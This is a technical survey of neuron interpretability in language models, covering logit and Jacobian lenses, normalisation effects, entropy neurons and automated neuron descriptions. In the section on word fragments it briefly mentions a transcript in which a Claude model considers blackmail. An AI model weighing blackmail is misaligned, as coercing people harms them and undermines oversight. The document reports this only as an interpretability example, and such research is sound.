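A layer could make its prediction by raising the score of the right token or by lowering the scores of its rivals. To find out which was more common, Geva and colleagues ran WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 sentences and applied the logit lens before and after each MLP layer. They looked at saturation events, in which the token the model finally predicts rises to first place and stays there, and elimination events, in which the leading token loses first place. For each sentence, they used the elimination event that pushed the leading token furthest down the ranking.

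They then took the ten longest contributions in the layer and recorded their scores for the rising or falling token. The table shows averages over all events.

| Model and event | Highest of the ten scores | Mean score | Lowest of the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token rises to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, token rises to first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
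| WikiLM, token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Tokens that rose to the top usually had strong support from a few neurons. Tokens that lost first place had a mean score near zero, so the ten neurons did not push them down on balance. Geva and colleagues conclude that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a leading token falls behind because others overtake it. This nearly happens to "cat" in the worked example, where its score rises but the score of "dog" rises faster.

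The high scores of the rising tokens are weak evidence for this, since the researchers selected those events because the token rose. The near-zero scores of the falling tokens are more informative, but they cover only ten neurons, and thousands of small negative scores from the other neurons could add up to a large negative score.

Zero is also an arbitrary dividing line. If we add the same vector to every token vector, all of a neuron's scores shift by the same amount and the model's probabilities do not change. In the worked example, adding (1, 0) to each token vector changes neuron 2's scores from −1, +2 and +1 to −2, +1 and 0. The neuron no longer counts as promoting "the", although the model behaves as before. Comparing each score with the neuron's average over the vocabulary would remove this ambiguity.

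The pattern also changed in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some contributions gave the leading token very large positive scores and others strongly lowered its score. To find the neurons responsible, Geva and colleagues sorted all the output vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. A few clusters, containing 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM, accounted for the extreme scores. Some of these neurons were in the upper layers and promoted rare, unlikely tokens, while others appeared throughout the model and promoted very common ones.

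Both groups were active mostly on inputs of three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. The researchers suggest that neurons promoting unlikely tokens may let a finished prediction pass through the last layers unchanged, because a low-ranked token can gain a lot without reaching the top. They did not test this directly. A reader would learn little about the text from such a neuron's top tokens, because the model is not going to produce them.

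The largest contributions carry some information about whether the model's prediction is already final. A simple rule based only on the clusters of the ten largest contributions was used to stop WikiLM early. It gave the full model's prediction 94.1% of the time and skipped 20% of the layers. Simple classifiers that used the residual stream or the whole MLP output did about as well, so the result does not show that splitting the output was necessary. The paper also used token lists to choose neurons whose activations could be raised to make GPT-2's text less toxic.

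### Projecting the input side

Geva and colleagues projected only output vectors. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to the attention matrices and to the neurons' input directions. An input direction $k$ does not add anything to the residual stream, so it is less obvious what its token scores would mean. The argument is that we can write $k$ as a weighted sum of token vectors. If $q$ is a list of weights with $U^\top q=k$, then

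$$k\cdot x=q\cdot(Ux)$$

The left side is the input to the neuron's nonlinearity. The right side multiplies each token's current score by that token's weight in $q$ and adds up the results. A large weight for "dog" therefore means the neuron responds when the residual stream already favours "dog".

Many lists satisfy the condition, and the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding would give the standard choice. Dar and colleagues instead use $Uk$, the dot product of $k$ with each token vector, as they do for output vectors, but the equality is then no longer exact. In the worked example, neuron 3 has the input direction (−1, 1). The pseudo-inverse gives the weights −0.5, 1 and 0.5 for "cat", "dog" and "the". Multiplying these by the current scores of 2, 1 and −2 and adding the results gives −1, the correct value. The simpler method gives the weights −1, 1 and 1, and a result of −3.

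This error is acceptable because people read only the top of the list. In GPT-2 medium, the top entries from the simpler method represented the original vector reasonably well, while those from the pseudo-inverse represented it poorly. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, the simpler method also shows how strongly the neuron would respond to each token's embedding.

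If both projections are meaningful, some neurons should have related token lists for their input and output. Dar and colleagues compared the top 100 tokens for each neuron's input direction and output vector in GPT-2 medium. In about 5% of neurons, the lists overlapped by at least 15%, often around a topic such as months, media or organs of the body. Two lists drawn at random from the vocabulary would share 0.2 tokens on average, so the overlap in these neurons is not due to chance. The other 95% are harder to interpret, because a neuron may respond to one thing and promote another, or one of its lists may be meaningless.

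Other experiments in the paper give mixed support. When the researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, the top tokens included "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but only for the MLP input directions, not the output vectors. They also compared two BERT models with different random starting weights. After projection, each layer in one model matched the same layer in the other, while the unprojected weights showed no clear pattern. This suggests that the vocabulary can serve as a common set of coordinates. The researchers used it to connect the lower part of one GPT-2 model to the top of another without further training. Only three of 11 attempts classified reviews clearly better than chance, with about 70% accuracy.

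The method can also start from tokens and find related neurons. Dar and colleagues took the token vectors for "cm", "kg" and "inches", subtracted the mean of all token vectors from each, and averaged the results. They then searched for the neurons most similar to this average, and several of those neurons had token lists about measurement.

### Gated neurons

The early studies used models with plain MLP layers. A gated neuron has three vectors to project, and both ends of each resulting token list matter. Gerstner and Schütze projected these vectors for six neurons in OLMo-7B and compared the lists with text that activated the neurons. For neuron 9766 in layer 28, all three vectors relate to "well" and similar tokens. Its highest activation was on "Oh", in a passage that continued "Oh, well". Neuron 10900 in layer 29 responds when the model is tending to predict words such as "today" or "nowadays"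 but not "these", and it promotes "these". This plausibly helps the model produce "these days".

Neuron 10972 in layer 30 shows why the sign matters. It promotes "when" if its activation is negative, which happens when time-related tokens are likely but "when" is not yet among the predictions. Someone who read only the top of its output list would miss this. The six neurons are not typical, however. Gerstner and Schütze chose them for their clear effects on particular tokens and warn of cherry-picking, and all six are in the last few layers.

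Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They gave a language model the top and bottom 50 tokens for each of 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and thousands of learned features in other models, and asked it to describe each neuron or feature. To test how well a description explained the output, they amplified the neuron or feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think". Using the description, a second language model then had to pick the resulting text from three sets, two of which came from amplifying something else.

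Descriptions based on tokens did better on this test than descriptions based on text that activates the neuron, but worse at predicting which text would activate it. The gaps on the two tests were as large as 30 percentage points. Combining both sources usually gave the best results. Amplification probably favours the token lists somewhat, because it makes a neuron's direct effect on the scores unusually strong. Still, both kinds of description can be right about different sides of the same component. For example, one learned feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

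None of this tells us which lists are worth reading. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose kurtosis as a guide. For a list of token scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4\right]-3$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. If 50 tokens out of 50,000 had the same high score and the rest had none, the kurtosis would be about 995. In OLMo-2 7B, output vectors typically had a kurtosis near zero before training, and it rose sharply early in training, especially in the middle and final layers. The researchers also tested two older models, using neurons that others had already linked to a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. But a high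 kurtosis means only that a few tokens stand out, and those tokens may not share a meaning. Tokens that rarely appeared in training can have extreme vectors, and the researchers had to exclude them.

Most neurons have lower kurtosis, possibly because they mix several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, therefore looks for directions $v$ that are close to a neuron's weight vector $w$ but have more sharply peaked token scores. It minimises

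$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\big)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding a direction, the method masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times for each vector. Each direction then gets its own token list and description.

The researchers tested descriptions of gate directions by asking a language model to write sentences that matched each one. In two layers of Gemma-2-2B, the sentences for 46% to 47% of the descriptions activated the neuron significantly more than neutral text did, compared with 17% to 24% for a random baseline. They also tried plain projection on 20 neurons, taking the top 50 tokens as one concept, the next 50 as another, and so on. Only 10% of those descriptions passed. The top tokens of a gate direction therefore seem to be a poor indicator of what activates the neuron, at least in these layers. This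 result is evidence against using projection on the input side, but the researchers didn't test it on output vectors, for which Geva and colleagues introduced the method.

ROTATE's lists contain very different tokens from those produced by plain projection. In a sample of 20 gate directions, 97.1% of its top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so a typical ROTATE token scores barely higher on the original vector than a random one. Such a token may therefore not be part of what the neuron encodes. The sentence test suggests that the descriptions are not arbitrary, but they were based on activating text as well as tokens.

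The researchers removed one ROTATE direction at a time from a neuron's output vector and used a special prompt to make the model put the remaining vector into words. Tokens from the removed direction became 87% to 90% less frequent, while tokens from the neuron's other directions became slightly more frequent on average. This supports the claim that the directions can be separated, but the test used an artificial prompt, so it does not show what the neuron does in ordinary text.

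The method can also interpret a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity, where it promotes "negative" and "positive". On the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is −4.53, which reverses the scores, so it promotes "until", "wasn't" and "waiting", along with words for "until" in Spanish and French. ROTATE's more detailed readings take about 3.8 hours on one high-end GPU for a single layer of this model, whereas plain projection takes one matrix multiplication.

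## When vocabulary readings mislead

Plain projection skips everything between the neuron and the model's output, including any later layers and the final normalisation. The token list describes what the neuron does only if the normalisation changes little, the neuron's layer uses the same directions as the last layer, later layers leave the neuron's contribution intact, and the neuron works by changing particular tokens' scores. Even then, a person has to interpret the tokens. Each of these assumptions fails for some neurons or models.

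### The final normalisation

In the example with "cat", "dog" and "the", the layer changes the residual stream from (2, 1) to (3, 3). Suppose the model applies RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates.

| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Raw lead of "cat" over "the" | 4 | 6 |
| Divisor | 1.58 | 3 |
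| Lead after normalisation | 2.53 | 2 |

The layer raises the raw-score lead of "cat" over "the" from 4 to 6. But it also makes the vector longer, which nearly doubles the divisor, so the lead after division falls from 2.53 to 2. The odds of "cat" against "the" fall from about 12.6:1 to 7.4:1.

Direct logit attribution freezes the divisor at its final value of 3, so the layer's share of the lead is 2/3 and the original vector's is 4/3. These add up to the correct total of 2, but the layer's share is positive even though the lead would be larger without the layer.

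We can work out exactly how far the two answers differ. Let $A$ be a part's frozen-scale share of a score difference, $S$ the final score difference, and $k$ the divisor with the part present, divided by the divisor with it removed. The part's true direct effect, meaning the final difference minus what it would be without the part, is

$$kA-(k-1)S$$

Here $k$ is 1.90, which gives 1.26 − 1.79 = −0.53. The frozen scale is safe if $k$ is close enough to 1 that $(k-1)S$ is small compared with $A$. A short contribution usually meets this condition, unless its share $A$ is also close to zero.

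In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that on real text, the frozen-scale estimate for GPT-2 small's attention heads was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect. They looked only at the correct token's score, so part of the error may be a shift common to all tokens, which would not affect the probabilities. The approximation seems to work better for single neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP layer to their average activations, and the effect on the model's loss was about the same whether or not they froze the divisor. A neuron probably changes the length of the residual stream much less than a whole attention head does.

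Recomputing the divisor with the part removed fixes this and takes one extra normalisation, but the resulting exact effects no longer add up. In the example, removing neuron 1 alone gives an effect of about 1.1 and removing neuron 2 alone gives −0.7, but removing both gives −0.5 rather than the sum of about 0.4. The frozen scale is therefore suitable for dividing up a score, and the recomputed scale for measuring the effect of removing a part.

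Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, which brings the error to zero. Fine-tuning raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.1 on filtered test text, but it left the models overconfident. An explanation of a fine-tuned model also may not hold for the original.

Freezing the divisor also ties an explanation to one input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) froze the normalisation, attention weights and activation functions of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models at their values on a given text. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's output almost perfectly for that text, but not for nearby inputs.

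### Directions that change from layer to layer

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers, its average prediction differed from the model's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

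One cause is that later layers add vectors whose average is not zero, and the logit lens leaves that average out. Another is that the directions in which the residual stream varies most change gradually with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x)=U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell x+b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. To label a single neuron, we would project $A_\ell v$ instead of $v$ and leave out $b_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the neuron's activation.

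In early layers, the tuned lens may give nearly the same list for a neuron as plain projection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that in the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and the lens's better predictions came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$. This result also raises doubts about conclusions drawn from the tuned lens elsewhere. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the lens to argue that models first predict common tokens, then replace them with more fitting ones in deeper layers. If the early predictions in those models also come from a constant, the common tokens may be the lens's best prediction in the absence of information.

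Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens instead. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

For a neuron's output vector $v$, the product $UJ_\ell v$ then estimates which tokens $v$ makes more likely on average, at the current position or later ones, after the remaining layers act on it. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity.

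On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the top tokens of the Jacobian lens went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but showed meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, because its training rewards guessing the final answer early. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens ranked that concept highest on every set, although its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two. Removing its directions from the residual stream also changed the model's answers about twice as much on multi-step questions, measured by KL divergence.

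The improvement may not carry over to every model. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that the Jacobian lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens already works in GPT-2, so there may be little to correct. The choice of test matters too, since Gurnee and colleagues found that their own lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes the lens as limited but useful, for instance for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour. The *jacobian lens* folder on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has lenses already fitted for specific models.

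None of the lenses gave meaningful token lists in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Even in the layers where the Jacobian lens works, combinations of up to about 25 of its token directions accounted for at most 10% of the residual stream's variance. A neuron could therefore contribute mostly to directions that no short list of tokens describes.

The wrong coordinates can also hide a connection between two components. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compares what a middle-layer component adds with what a later component responds to. Projecting the first through the unembedding and the second through its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02. Using the later layer's coordinates for both raised the correlation to 0.28, and the link was stronger than a random control in 76% of cases.

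### Contributions that later layers erase or transform

A later layer can remove what an earlier one added. Suppose that in our example a later layer adds (−1.8, 0) whenever neuron 1 adds (2, 0). If we again ignore normalisation, then by direct logit attribution neuron 1 raises the lead of "cat" over "the" by 4 and the later layer lowers it by 3.6. Each figure correctly measures a direct contribution, but together they raise the lead by only 0.4. Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would greatly overestimate its importance.

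Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) documented a real case in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, using a four-layer model. They measured erasure with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the earlier output and $a$ the later one. In our example it is −0.9, meaning that the later layer removes 90% of neuron 1's contribution. In the four-layer model, six of the eight attention heads in the third layer together removed about 91% of the output of one head in the first layer. To check that the later heads were reacting to the earlier one, the researchers hid its output from the part of each later head that determines what it adds. After the third layer's attention heads had acted, 91% of the early output then remained in the residual stream, compared with 12% normally.

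They then wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. One, about something in a cupboard, should be completed with "bottom". According to the attribution, the early head strongly favoured "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the attribution hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence to predict the word. For other heads with high attributions, the same replacement changed the attribution considerably.

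An attribution that stays the same across prompts with different correct answers may be misleading. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts and replacing activations in the running model, since replacing activations captures indirect effects too. We can also compute the projection ratio between a neuron's contribution and the output of each later component.

The study covers one attention head in a small model, but early contributions seem easily lost in larger models too. In a 12-layer model with GPT-2's architecture, Oskin found that a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. A contribution can lose its direction when later layers erase it or turn it into something else.

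A vector can also have a strong effect through later layers even when its top tokens are meaningless. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A function vector is the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without solved examples of a task. Adding it can make the model perform the task without examples. Some vectors worked more than 90% of the time, yet their top tokens were incoherent. They worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, which left more than 20 layers to act on them.

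Nadaf also tried a form of tuned lens on 14 cases in which a vector worked but the logit lens could not find the answer in the unmodified model, and it helped in only one. However, this version could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it could not have corrected a rotation between layers, and a difference in directions could still explain the failures. Function vectors describe the whole residual stream, but a neuron's output vector might also have an effect that the logit lens misses, so an incoherent token list is not evidence that the neuron does nothing.

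Oskin tested how well output vectors alone identify the predictions that a component supports. On average, the vectors narrowed the candidates only to a seventh of the vocabulary, which would be about 7,200 tokens in GPT-2. A component's contribution depends about as much on when it is active as on its weights. Oskin therefore labels components by the predictions they help produce in actual text, a method that labeled close to half of the components in each model.

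### Neurons that act through the normalisation

A neuron can change the model's predictions without favouring any token. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the example and set it to zero in all three token vectors. The final residual stream is (3, 3, 0), and the lead of "cat" over "the" after normalisation is 2.45. A neuron then adds (0, 0, 6). Its score for every token is zero, but it makes the vector longer, so normalisation scales the vector down more and the lead falls to 1.41. The model becomes less confident, with the odds of "cat" against "the" dropping from about 11.6:1 to 4.1:1, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

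Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons, known as entropy neurons, in the last MLP layer of several models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The researchers ranked the 768 directions of GPT-2 small's residual stream by how strongly they affect token scores. The last dozen or so had almost no effect, and the entropy neurons' output vectors lay almost entirely within them. Freezing the divisor removed much of these neurons' effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

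One of these neurons, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, seems to protect the model against confident mistakes. When the model processed a passage that repeated itself, its predictions became much more certain. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average made them even more certain, reducing their entropy by up to a further 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

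Baroni and colleagues confirmed the explanation with their models that use a constant divisor instead of normalisation. Replacing the activations of three such neurons with their averages increased the loss of the original GPT-2 medium but did not change the loss of the version without normalisation.

A token list gives no sign of any of this, because sorting always puts some tokens at the top, however small their scores. Kurtosis does not solve the problem either, since it rescales the scores before comparing them. The signs to look for are a long output vector and unusually small differences between its token scores. A more direct check is the share of the output vector that lies in the directions with least effect:

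$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_0^\top v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are those directions, each of length 1. Stolfo and colleagues used the last 12 directions for GPT-2 small and the last 40 for Llama 2 7B. If $\rho$ is high, we should describe the neuron by its effect on the model's confidence.

Even neurons that do change token scores can have misleading lists. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall frequency of tokens in the training text, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. Someone who saw only the neuron's list would expect it to make the predictions more unusual.

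### Word fragments and chance patterns

A vocabulary list can show only single tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits appears as a fragment. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a transcript in which a Claude model considers blackmail, the Jacobian lens could show only "black", which a reader who did not know the context might have taken for a colour. "Photosynthesis" likewise appeared as "phot".

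Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a lens for about 12,700 whole words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, then averaged the model's residual stream at the end of those passages. Correcting these averages for what the words have in common gave one direction per word. This "template lens" identified "blackmail" directly. It worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer ones. But it can find only words on the list, it sometimes shows the final answer too early, and a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top.

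Annotators also found concepts in the lists of random vectors, so the share of neurons with a readable list means little unless it is compared with the share for random vectors. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any interpretability method with simple alternatives such as random directions.

A model can be easy to read and still perform poorly. Oskin trained eight copies of the same small model, and three ended up clearly worse at predicting text. All three scored higher than the other five on a measure of how well a neuron's weights reveal the inputs that activate it. The early layers of the three worse copies represented much less variety, which probably made them easier to describe.

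### Checks for a published token list

A reader should look for the following before accepting a token list as a description of a neuron:

1. The researchers say how they chose the neuron and how many others had lists they could not interpret.
2. The annotators also judged lists from random vectors, without knowing which lists were real.
3. The list includes both the highest and the lowest tokens, and the neuron's activation is usually of the sign that the description assumes. In gated models, Oskin found that nearly half of the components supporting a prediction had negative activations.
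4. For a neuron outside the last few layers, a lens that corrects for the change in directions gives a similar list.
5. The output vector does not lie mainly in directions that the unembedding almost ignores.
6. Raising the neuron's activation in the running model, with the normalisation recomputed, makes the listed tokens more likely on several prompts with different correct answers.

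## Naming a component from the text that activates it

A token list can show what a component promotes, but not when the component is active. To find that out, we can collect text on which its activation is high and describe what the passages have in common. Geva and colleagues did this by hand in their 2020 study of key-value memories. Language models now do most of the work:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages on which the component is most active.
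2. Show some of them to a person or a language model (the explainer), usually with the most active tokens highlighted, and ask for a short description.
3. Use the description to predict the component's activations on new text, and score it by how well the predictions match.

The procedure works for neurons and learned features. The learned features in this section come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct a vector using a few active features from a large set, and from transcoders, which use a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

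### From GPT-4 to a trained simulator

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated both describing neurons and scoring the descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a description of a GPT-2 neuron, then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of a text from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

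According to OpenAI's announcement of "Language models can explain neurons in language models", GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and humans wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Its main improvement was to generate 25 candidates for each description and keep the highest-scoring one. For one neuron in the last layer, the passages that activated it most strongly included a securities notice, a bug report, and texts in Russian and Italian. A candidate about "technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

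Scoring so many candidates with a large model would be expensive, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the simulator. The whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert who could check the scores and revise.

The trained simulator may favour machine-written descriptions because it learned from them, so the researchers repeated the comparison with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it.

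### What the scores reward

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow. The choice of test text can determine which description scores higher.

Suppose the activation is always 0 or 1, and half of the active cases follow "don't". One test set has 1,000 tokens, mostly from top passages, and contains 20 active cases of "stop" and one inactive case. The other has 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, with 20 active cases and 80 inactive ones. If the simulator follows each description exactly, the correlations are:

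| Description | Mostly top passages | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad description scores best on the first test set because that set contains almost no cases where "stop" appears and the feature is inactive. Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 top passages and five random ones. Including random passages lowers the scores of very vague descriptions, but five are unlikely to include many that resemble the top passages without activating the feature.

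Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a description should mainly separate text that activates a feature from text that does not. They propose several ways to score this with less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage, then predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. A description can score well if it identifies the right kind of text, even if it is wrong about which token activates the feature.

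Their fuzzing score does test whether the description fits the specific tokens. The language model sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting fits the description. In passages that do not activate the feature, the highlighted tokens are random, according to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page. Suppose a feature activates on "the" only in legal documents, but its description is "the word 'the'". That description would score well on fuzzing, because random highlights mostly fall on other words, but badly on detection, because almost every English passage contains "the".

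Another way to score a description is to use it as a search query and check whether it matches activating passages better than non-activating ones. This needs only a small model, so it can be run on much more text.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a sorting test in which a language model sees the top passages for two features and a new passage, and decides which feature the new passage is more likely to activate. The test uses no written description, and guessing would be right half the time. A feature scores well if its passages resemble each other and differ from the other feature's. Two features chosen at random usually concern unrelated things, so a vague idea of each may be enough to sort the new passage correctly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used the test in *Circuit Tracing* to compare neurons with transcoder features.

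A description can score well because it names something that tends to occur alongside the real cause. For example, a neuron might activate on exclamation marks but be tested on film reviews in which only the enthusiastic ones contain them. The description "enthusiasm" would then score well on detection, although the neuron would not activate on an enthusiastic review without an exclamation mark. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text for this reason.

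Anthropic's contrastive test is better suited to finding such errors. It uses pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible except for one concept. If a feature is active on only one sentence, a language model has to use the feature's top passages to predict which one. The researchers often found features that should have been equally active on both sentences but were not, such as a "flower" feature that was active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In these cases, either the feature or their interpretation of it was less precise than it seemed.

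Small differences in these scores are also hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a standard automated description test five times on the same SAE. The scores averaged 0.839, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. When Chanin compared closely related SAEs, variation between training runs and checkpoints obscured any effect of their design. Chanin could check some other SAE benchmarks against artificial data with known features, but not this one, because the artificial features have no meaning to describe in words.

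### Sampling across the activation range

The passages shown to the explainer matter as much as those used in the test. If a neuron responds strongly to one topic and moderately to three others, the passages that activate it most may cover only the first topic, and the neuron will seem to have a single meaning. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were also active on text unrelated to the Bible. They used only the top-activating passages, but acknowledge that the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on weaker activations.

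Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the passages used to describe an SAE feature. The passages that activated the feature most strongly gave concise descriptions that often did not fit the other text that activated it. Randomly chosen activating passages gave descriptions that covered more cases but sometimes fit the strongest activations less well. Passages taken from each tenth of the activation range could give descriptions too broad to be useful.

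To sample passages, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, sort a transcoder feature's activations by strength into 20 bins and give each activation in a bin of size $n$ the weight $1/n^{0.9}$. The bin's total weight is then $n^{0.1}$, so a bin with 10,000 weak activations is only about twice as likely to supply the first passage as a bin with ten strong ones. The researchers consider the passages with the strongest activations a more sensible choice for neurons, whose activations they describe as often noisy. But if the weaker activations affect the model's predictions, leaving them out makes the description simpler without making it more accurate.

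A wider sample does not help much if the explainer has to describe it all in one phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) therefore uses several language-model agents to list possible explanations, break them into single ideas and group the ideas into separate meanings. Another agent then revises each description using the neuron's activations.

CircuitLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, groups the passages that activate a feature before describing them. It puts two passages in the same group if largely the same earlier features and attention heads caused the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, features had an average of 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. A feature with several groups can still have a single meaning. The groups for feature 619 in layer 12 covered different subjects, but in all of them the feature responded to things the text had already mentioned or marked with words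 such as "the" and "this".

### Describing the effect as well as the input

Even a perfect description of when a component is active may not explain what the component does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be helping the model predict a capital letter in the next word, or counting sentences. The activating text would be the same in both cases.

The reverse also happens. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, but those passages have no simple pattern. The effect is much easier to describe than the input. To score a description $z$ of an effect, they compare text that the model generates with and without an intervention on the feature:

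$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text with intervention})-\log p(z\mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

The probabilities come from a second language model. A positive score means the changed text makes the description more likely. A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look easy to describe, so the researchers compare features only at equal intervention strength, measured by KL divergence.

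Besides projecting a component onto the vocabulary, Gur-Arieh and colleagues set its activation to a high value on 32 random prompts and measured the average change in each token's score. Unlike plain projection, this includes the effects of later layers. They gave the most affected tokens to an explainer, either alone or with text that activates the component.

One study compared descriptions based on activating text with descriptions based on the vocabulary projection for 100 SAE features where both were accurate. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the vocabulary description was a more general version of the one based on activating text. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. The sample probably excluded many of the most confusing features, because both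 descriptions had to be accurate.

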